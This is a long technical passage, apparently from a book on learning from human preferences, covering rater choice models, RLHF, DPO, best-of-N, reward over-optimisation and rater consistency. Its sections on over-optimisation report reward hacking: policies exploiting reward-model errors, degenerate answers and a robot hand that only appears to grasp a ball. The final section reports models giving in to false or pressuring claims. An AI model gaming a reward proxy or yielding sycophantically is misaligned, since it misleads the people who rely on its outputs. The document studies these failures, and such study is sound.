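When outcomes depend on luck, the general version of regret compares each action's expected result with that of the best action. Buying a losing lottery ticket and buying a winning one then have the same regret, because the decision was equally bad, whereas partial return gives the winning ticket a higher score.

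Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people recruited online. The participants first learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, in which the van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers measured each model's average prediction error on choices they had not used to tune it. Guessing 50% every time gives an error of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Regret was clearly better, but neither model predicted individual choices very well.

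Regret also produced better behaviour when the researchers learned rewards from small sets of these choices. With larger sets, both models led to near-optimal driving. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial return model. Without that data, the partial return model led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

One reason for such failures is the arbitrary constant. If a program adds 2 points to the reward for every step, the van gains a point per step instead of losing one. The partial returns of two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. But the van's best strategy is now to drive around forever without arriving. Regret avoids this because changing the best strategy also changes which clips show good decisions.

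*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a further problem, in which people judge decisions but the program treats their choices as reports of reward. An action's advantage is the negative of its regret, so the best action in any situation has an advantage of zero and all others are below zero. A van that always takes the action with the highest advantage drives well. But if the program adds up advantages as though they were rewards, a small error can be serious. If it estimates the advantage of going round a harmless loop as 0.01 instead of 0, doing so a thousand times appears to earn 10 points.

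Most training of language models treats a whole answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that this largely removes the difference between the preference models. They expect the difference to matter more when developers train language models on longer series of decisions. For example, a rater who watches an AI agent book a trip could judge either the price of the tickets or how sensibly the agent searched.

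### Training raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose, whereas the usual response to a wrong model is to find a better one. They used the same delivery game and taught all participants its rewards. They then randomly assigned participants to groups, which they steered towards partial return, steered towards regret, or left alone.

In groups of about 40, showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their choices significantly towards the displayed quantity, although nobody told them to use it. Developers can't do this in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward they are trying to learn. The researchers therefore also taught people, in groups of ten, to calculate the quantities themselves, and found significant effects for both.

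In a new game with a spaceship, people trained on partial return still followed it, but training on regret made no significant difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Untrained participants' choices were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

Changing the question takes much less work. Some participants saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the question about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards partial return, and the question about decisions had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither reworded question had its intended effect to a significant degree. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start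 with?", moved people significantly towards regret instead of the related model the researchers were aiming for.

When people's choices fit the model more closely, the program generally learned better rewards from them, with one exception. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of partial return itself. Getting people to fit a model doesn't help if choices that follow it don't contain enough information to recover the goal.

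One objection is that this changes the rater to suit the method. The researchers reply that they change only how people express their preferences, and leave the underlying reward alone. That fairly describes their experiments, because the rewards were part of the rules of the game. It is harder to apply when raters have to form their own view. If a developer asked which of two answers about stomach pain has the better immediate outcome, raters might well choose the soothing one, and it would be odd to say that only the expression of their preference had changed. But there is no neutral question to use instead, because "Which do you prefer?" leaves each rater to decide what to judge, and they may decide differently. Telling raters what to judge seems reasonable if the developer can defend the criterion on its own merits, but much less so if the only reason for it is to suit the algorithm.

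### How much each choice counts

Many versions of the Bradley-Terry model include a rationality parameter λ, which represents how reliably a person picks the output with the higher score:

P(A over B) = σ(λ(s_A − s_B))

With λ = 0 the person chooses at random, and as λ grows they become almost certain to choose the higher-scoring output. If A scores 1.10 higher, the probability of choosing it is 55% with λ = 0.2, 75% with λ = 1 and 90% with λ = 2. A single λ for everybody adds nothing, because doubling it and halving all the scores gives the same predictions. λ becomes useful when it varies between raters or comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it for each comparison, with lower values for choices that probably reflect a cognitive bias.

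Suppose 40 hurried raters and 20 careful ones compare the soothing answer about ibuprofen with the one that mentions ulcers. Thirty of the hurried raters choose the soothing answer, and 15 of the careful ones choose the warning. If every choice counts equally, the soothing answer wins 35 to 25 and scores 0.34 higher. If the developer sets λ to 0.2 for the hurried raters and leaves it at 1 for the careful ones, the warning scores about 0.57 higher.

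The correction works here because the careful raters provide evidence in the other direction. Without them, the same change would raise the soothing answer's estimated advantage from 1.10 to 5.5, because under the model, very unreliable raters reach 75% agreement only when the scores are far apart. A low λ represents random error, not systematic bias, so reducing it can limit the influence of biased choices when there are better ones to rely on, but it can't correct a bias that all the raters share.

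Developers also need to know which choices are biased. Raters may prefer a long answer because its length impresses them or because it contains something important. If a bias detector flags both kinds of choice, the reward model will learn less from some of the best judgments.

### Models without a single scale

A general preference model drops the latent score. It takes two outputs together and returns the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other, so it can represent cycles. But these probabilities alone don't determine which output to produce. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating training as a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing outputs that raters prefer to the other's. At the Nash equilibrium, neither policy can improve its chances by changing, and raters prefer each policy's outputs at least half the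 time against any opponent's.

Suppose raters choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 70% of the time. If they compare all the pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score, because B wins the most comparisons. A policy that only maximises this score always produces B, even though most raters prefer A to B. In the Nash solution, the policy produces A 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%. Raters then prefer its outputs half the time on average, whichever of the three a rival produces.

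A general preference model represents raters' choices more faithfully than a reward model does, but it will also learn any biases in those choices, such as a preference for flattering answers. It also takes more work to use. Ranking 100 outputs by direct comparison involves 4,950 pairs, while a reward model needs only 100 scores. A random mixture of answers may also be hard to justify to a user who wants the best one.

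The Bradley-Terry model may not need to get the probabilities right. Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order. In the earlier example with observed rates of 75%, 75% and 60%, the fitted model got every percentage wrong but still ranked A above B and B above C. When raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank outputs by their number of wins. If the outputs really do lie on one scale and the chance of winning rises with the gap between them, better outputs win more often, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

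That defence is convincing for picking the best of several answers to one question. It is weaker when raters compare some pairs far more often than others. The program then calculates many of the score gaps by adding up others, so errors in those gaps can change the ranking.

Ranking outcomes correctly may also not be enough when a system has to take risks. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who never makes a mistake when comparing the outcomes will rank the prize first, safety second and the loss last in both cases. Occasional mistakes would give more information, since people make fewer of them when the gap in value is large, but a program can work out the size of the gap from them only if its model of how people choose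 is right.

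## Training a system on human preferences

Developers who can turn choices into scores can train a policy to produce outputs that score highly.

### RLHF step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a language model that continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and went through four steps:

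1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The result was the starting policy.
2. The team sampled between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.
3. The team trained a reward model to predict the comparisons.
4. The policy answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. This step used no new human judgments.

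In step 3, training minimises this loss:

loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward model's score. The loss is the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, averaged over the comparisons. A comparison contributes 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong therefore have the most influence on training.

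Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. They solved the problem by processing each ranking as one unit.

The algorithm in step 4 was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how much the policy changes at each update. It doesn't maximise the score alone. The full objective is:

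average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting policy π_start. It is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_start(y|x)) over the trained policy's answers. If the policy hasn't changed, the divergence is 0. If every answer it now gives is ten times as likely as it was at the start, the divergence is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The KL weight β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

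According to Stiennon and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on and discourages the policy from giving the same kind of answer every time.

### The best policy under the penalty

For any reward model and any β, a formula gives the policy that maximises the objective:

π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_start(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

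r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_start(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Putting this into the objective for a single prompt and simplifying leaves:

β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* gives the highest possible value.

The formula shows what a small β does. Suppose the question about ibuprofen has three possible answers. Answer A is soothing, and B warns about ulcers. Answer C repeats "ask your doctor" for two pages, and the starting policy produces it about once in a million attempts. No rater has seen anything like C, and the reward model wrongly gives it a very high score.

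| Answer | Score | Starting policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (soothing) | 0 | 80% | 60% | 35% | 0.2% |
| B (warning) | 1 | 20% | 40% | 64% | 2% |
| C (repetitive) | 5 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 98% |

Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 helps, because the policy gives the warning more often. Reducing it further to 0.25 makes the policy give the useless answer nearly every time. The reward model doesn't change, but its mistake about C only matters once the optimisation is strong enough.

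Developers can't apply the formula directly to a language model, because calculating Z(x) would mean summing a term for every possible answer. PPO approaches the best policy gradually by generating answers and adjusting their probabilities.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid training a separate reward model. They started from the expression for the reward above. A comparison depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, and β ln Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy's own probabilities:

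loss = −average of ln σ(β ln(π(y_chosen|x)/π_start(y_chosen|x)) − β ln(π(y_rejected|x)/π_start(y_rejected|x)))

This method, known as DPO, raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It makes the largest changes for pairs in which the language model currently ranks the rejected answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

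If raters choose B over A three times out of four, the gap between their scores under the Bradley-Terry model is ln 3. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of B against A by 3. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum here because DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty and changes only the training method.

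DPO did at least as well as PPO in tests on summarisation, dialogue and sentiment control, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It is also simpler and takes less compute, because the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. Its drawback is that it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, which can't include judgments of new kinds of answer that the policy becomes more likely to produce.

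### Best-of-N

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N, the policy generates N answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. This takes N times as much computation for every prompt, but it is easy to set up and study.

Best-of-N also moves the outputs away from the starting policy, and the size of this move has a simple formula. Rank every answer that the starting policy could give by the proportion u of its answers that score lower. For an answer to win, the other N − 1 draws must all score below it, which makes answers at rank u more likely than before by a factor of N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, ln N + (N − 1) ln u, over the winning answers. The average of ln u among winners is −1/N, so:

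KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, and for N = 1,000 it is 5.9. Each further doubling of N adds about 0.7. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 answers is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Further gains therefore soon require many more answers.

The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper limit. For example, a policy that can only answer "yes" or "no", with equal probability, can't diverge by more than ln 2 = 0.69 however many answers it draws.

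### Games and simulated robots

In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches a program act and gives it positive or negative feedback, and the program learns to predict that feedback. Other researchers asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues note that these early methods dealt with much simpler tasks than their own, often relied on hand-designed features, and in one case used simulated raters.

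Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds instead of whole attempts. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the team could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier projects with less than ten times as much human work. The team trained the policy and the reward model while the contractors were comparing clips, so people kept judging new behaviour as the policy changed.

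The team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. The researchers measured success by the true score, which the program never received. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program learned a good deal in most of them, but in *Qbert* it never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, human feedback worked better than training on the true score with a similar algorithm. Raters rewarded progress towards passing other cars, while the game gave points only for passing them. The team ran each task only once with human raters, so small differences don't mean much.

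The simulated robot's backflip had no true score, so the researchers judged it by watching. They had also made the comparisons themselves, which makes the backflip weaker evidence than the game scores.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training made results much worse. In *Pong*, for example, the program sometimes played endless rallies because it had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and nobody was judging the program's new behaviour.

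### Summaries and instructions

Language tasks rarely have a true score, so researchers have mostly measured success by asking people for more preferences. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and based their main result on the same kind of human judgment they had used in training. They also asked raters to score summaries out of 7. A larger model trained on comparisons got full marks for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for a model of the same size trained only by imitation and 23% for the human-written summaries.

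Other tests suggest that the reward model had learned something about content. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%).

The study doesn't show that comparisons are the best use of raters' time. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the team didn't have the resources to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations and test how well a model trained to imitate them would do.

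Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to nearly anything customers asked for, including stories, brainstorming and factual questions. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do.

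Part of this gain came from imitation, because InstructGPT had also learned from the contractors' written answers and GPT-3 had not. In a fairer test of the comparisons, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only by imitation, so the comparisons clearly improved on imitation alone.

The contractors who judged the models had also produced training data, so they might have been rewarding their own tastes. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group who had produced none of the data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This makes it unlikely that the model had only learned the habits of particular people, but it doesn't rule out tastes that both groups shared. Both groups also had to guess what each customer wanted, because they hadn't written the customers' prompts.

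The InstructGPT team also measured qualities other than preference. On tasks where the answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias, and RLHF made it worse at some standard language tasks, such as translating French. Mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text greatly reduced these losses. Preference training can therefore improve qualities that raters care about without improving everything, and a preference score alone wouldn't have shown which qualities improved and which didn't.

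### When optimisation goes too far

Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of policies with different values of β and asked people to judge the summaries they produced. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse while the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model tended to prefer summaries that people liked less. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

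Studying overoptimisation in detail with human raters would take an enormous number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. In each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

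The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score well:

- Best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. If, for example, a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 and corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to results they had already seen.

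With larger reward models, policies could gain more before their scores began to decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

Two kinds of error help explain the curves. Suppose the small model's score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then only 2 points better on average, because selecting high scores also selects answers whose scores were raised by noise. This makes the gains smaller than expected but wouldn't make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better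 in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

The KL penalty is the usual protection against this, but in these experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-N for the same improvement.

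The experiment leaves out mistakes by human raters. The gold model's choices were correct by definition, but people can approve of something that only looks right, such as a robot hand that seems to grasp a ball. A policy trained on people's choices can exploit their mistakes as well as the reward model's.

### Later tests

Collecting new comparisons during training should help, because raters see the outputs the reward model is getting wrong. If each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d and starts with an equally good reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·ln k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds, again with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach,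 though it limited how far the policy could improve.

DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The study measured true quality by how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the trained model's outputs, so its measure of success was also based on preference. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in quality.

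Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the average gain can't exceed:

s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise this limit, and a policy that keeps optimising risks exploiting errors in the reward model. The logarithm grows very slowly, so with p = 1, increasing M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the limit only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

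Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached grew roughly with √(ln M), as the theory suggested, even when they added random error that reversed about a third of the choices. However, a curve based on ln M fitted the smallest reward model about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. They did not test human raters, and random reversals don't show what happens when many people make the same mistake.

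### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers now get some of their comparisons from AI feedback, in which a language model judges the outputs instead of a person. People may supply only a written rubric, a list of criteria for the model to apply. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give two points for mentioning signs of bleeding and one for advising the person to stop taking the drug. AI feedback is much cheaper than having people read every answer, but the people who write the rubric have to anticipate what will matter. They may forget to penalise a false claim that a careful reader would have noticed.

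Some tasks don't need a judge because a program can check the response, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct or whether a text follows a precise instruction. Lambert describes asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", and then for a goldfish poem without that rule. A developer can automatically mark the first poem as the better response to the full instruction. These checks avoid many of the errors of a learned reward model, but they cover only what the program tests, so a dull poem still passes if every sentence starts with "g".

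Human comparisons remain useful where quality is a matter of judgment. According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular language models. Midjourney trains its image generator on users' choices among several pictures. Because human data is expensive, new teams often use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead. Developers also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks that are difficult for the best models.

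Developers usually need to buy comparisons more than once. Lambert says comparisons work best when they involve outputs from a recent version of the model being trained, because different models write in different ways. A typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and Meta collected the comparisons for its language model Llama 2 in 14 stages. Teams often discard much of the early data while they and the raters work out what the instructions mean.

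Very little of this data is public. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and the methods they used to collect it. The largest recent releases are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company Nvidia. Outsiders also don't know the balance of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models. Even a full count of each wouldn't show how much human raters influenced the models, because the AI judges may have learned from human comparisons.

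## How consistent raters are

A reward model can learn a preference only if raters express one fairly reliably. Suppose one rater picks the soothing answer about ibuprofen and another picks the warning. They may hold settled views that differ, or they may both be close to guessing. Asking each of them again a week later would help show which, but developers rarely do this. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always have a preference to report. They point out that the most widely used preference datasets hardly ever contain the same person's judgment of the same output twice.

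### Agreement with others and with oneself

Most published figures measure how often different people agree. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training comparisons agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group of contractors did so about 77% of the time. Rates were similar in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, at 73% among researchers and 67% among raters.

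Agreement is lower for HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. When Wu had 50 people compare pairs from the same dataset, their choices matched the existing labels only 56% of the time.

Two raters guessing at random would agree half the time, so 63% is not far above chance. If every pair had a correct answer and all raters made independent mistakes at the same rate, 73% agreement would mean that each rater is wrong about 16% of the time, and 63% would mean about 25%. But the same figures could arise without any mistakes, because raters with different values can consistently prefer different answers.

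Test-retest reliability measures how often one person gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions. It helps distinguish raters who have firm but opposing preferences from raters who are guessing. If raters split evenly between two responses and each has a firm preference, two randomly chosen raters agree half the time, but each rater gives the same answer on both occasions. If everyone guesses at random, both agreement rates are 50%.

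In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, each of the 15 experts judged 30 pairs twice, with at least ten other pairs in between. Individual experts repeated their own answers 78% to 93% of the time. All five experts on a panel agreed on only 42% of pairs.

Random error alone probably can't explain both results. If each expert gave the more popular answer 84% of the time and erred at random on the rest, all five would agree on about 42% of pairs, but each would repeat their own answer only about 73% of the time. Even the least consistent expert repeated their answers more often than that, so some of the disagreement probably came from stable differences between experts. Memory may explain part of the gap, though. The experts typically took 21 to 28 seconds per pair, so they could see a pair again after about four minutes. They also specialized in the kind of painting they judged,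 and ordinary raters reading unfamiliar text may well be less consistent.

A rater can have high test-retest reliability and still be judging the wrong thing. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean comforting would pick the soothing answer every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding.

### Answers without a preference behind them

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly correlated with their own answers to the same questions at another time. They distinguish four things that a rater's answer may reflect:

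- A non-attitude: the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference: the rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form a different one tomorrow.
- A measurement artifact: the rater misreads the output, misunderstands the scale or isn't paying attention.
- A genuine preference: the rater has a real view. It should be stable over time, survive a change of wording and fit what the rater thinks and does elsewhere.

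Each kind of answer calls for a different response. A developer should discard non-attitudes, but would do better to change the question when raters construct their preferences, and to rewrite the instructions when raters misunderstand them.

PRISM is a dataset in which people scored language models' answers on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for cases where one person had given nearly the same material scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical, and the two scores differed by 35 points on average.

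One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would produce such scores. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive, so the researchers called this a constructed preference. A third gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the question, probably because they hadn't read it properly on one occasion. In total, the researchers counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference.

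These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers assumed that nobody could have a real preference about small talk, and then found that every inconsistent score for small talk was a non-attitude. They also didn't require the earlier conversation to match, and someone might reasonably score "You're welcome" higher after good advice than after bad.

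The broader figures for PRISM are harder to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues count 136 of 683 pairs (20%) as inconsistent in their main analysis and 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) in a later check, and they don't clearly explain the difference. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers. In nearly all the others, people had given different scores to different answers to the same prompt, which is not inconsistent.

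One objection is that a statistical model of noise can deal with unstable answers. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and a developer can train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but argue that it fails when raters have no preference at all (a non-attitude) or when their answers follow something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question. The point about irrelevant influences seems stronger than the one about non-attitudes. If raters click at random between two equally good greetings, the Bradley-Terry model correctly learns that the greetings are about equally good. Non-attitudes are more of a problem when developers use scores, as in PRISM, because one person's 10 or 100 can noticeably move an average.

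### When wording changes the answer

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three to be equivalent. A person's two scores for an equivalent pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns.

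Averaging cancels out some of these inconsistencies but not others. About the same share of people scored the two requests in a pair more than 30 points apart for the reactor pair (24%) as for a pair about finding weaknesses in an app (22%). But the two app requests had almost the same average score (48 and 49), while the reactor requests averaged 80 and 65. The inconsistencies about the app cancelled out, as random error would, whereas the reactor wording moved people's scores in a shared direction.

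The reactor requests may not be equivalent, since ignoring alarms may sound more like sabotage. One researcher made all the decisions about which requests were equivalent, and also identified four pairs in which one request was more harmful than the other. On those pairs, people scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher 8% of the time, which is harder to explain as a reasonable reading of the words.

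### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms changes the majority's judgment of whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases. If that is right, a developer who ignores consistency could be training on the wrong label for nearly one prompt in five. The result depends heavily on how they measured consistency.

The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random, and treated a high ratio as inconsistency. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, either from all raters or from the more consistent half, and checked whether most of the five gave a harm score above 50.

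This measure doesn't test whether people repeat their answers. Suppose someone scores five requests about money at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some are innocent and others would help with fraud. This person may count as inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores next week. Someone who gives 100 to every request about harming children counts as perfectly consistent.

The same problem affects the finding that inconsistent raters are more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency shifts scores in one direction rather than just adding noise. But a theme in which every request is serious will produce scores that are both high and similar. Part of the relationship may therefore come from the themes rather than the raters. In the researchers' statistical model, inconsistency varied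 more between themes than between raters.

In the detailed results, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half of the raters judged them, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts give 18.6%. They also don't compare the counts with the effect of removing half the raters at random, which would presumably reverse some close majorities too.

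Even with a better measure, removing raters would mean deciding whose judgment counts. Here it would make the standard of harm stricter. That may be right, but the stricter raters' consistency isn't enough to justify it, because people can be consistently too strict. There was also no obvious group of bad raters to remove, since inconsistency varied gradually from person to person and traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

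### Choices that raters don't recognise

Wu tested consistency by secretly swapping people's choices. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

Each of Wu's 50 participants compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of these comparisons, a new page showed one answer, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Four of the ten times, it was the answer they had rejected. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the participant's explanation did not mention that anything was wrong. One person had chosen an answer about why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The swapped answer described the morning star as the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised it for being specific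 and accurate.

The 91% probably overstates how often people were fooled, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant mentioned it in the written explanation. In 69 cases, the explanation described the answer the person had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match either answer. Only 42 explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer. By the end of the study, 40% of participants had shown some awareness of the swaps.

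More importantly, the swap came after participants had chosen, so it would not have changed the label the developer records. The experiment shows that people have a weak grasp of the reasons for their choices, but not that the choices were wrong. People can easily forget which answer they picked when two are about equally good. Having people repeat the comparisons would test the labels directly, but Wu leaves this for future work. The result is a better argument against treating written explanations as proof that raters chose carefully than against trusting the labels.

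Replacing people with language models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a second experiment, Wu had 15 models choose between answers and give their reasons, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could still read their earlier reasons in the conversation. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected the claim nearly every time.

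Wu also correctly told the models what they had chosen and urged them to reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median model gave in 91% of the time. A language model's judgment can therefore depend heavily on what someone says to it afterwards. A developer who only wants labels can avoid this by recording the model's first answer.

### Why random error is the milder problem

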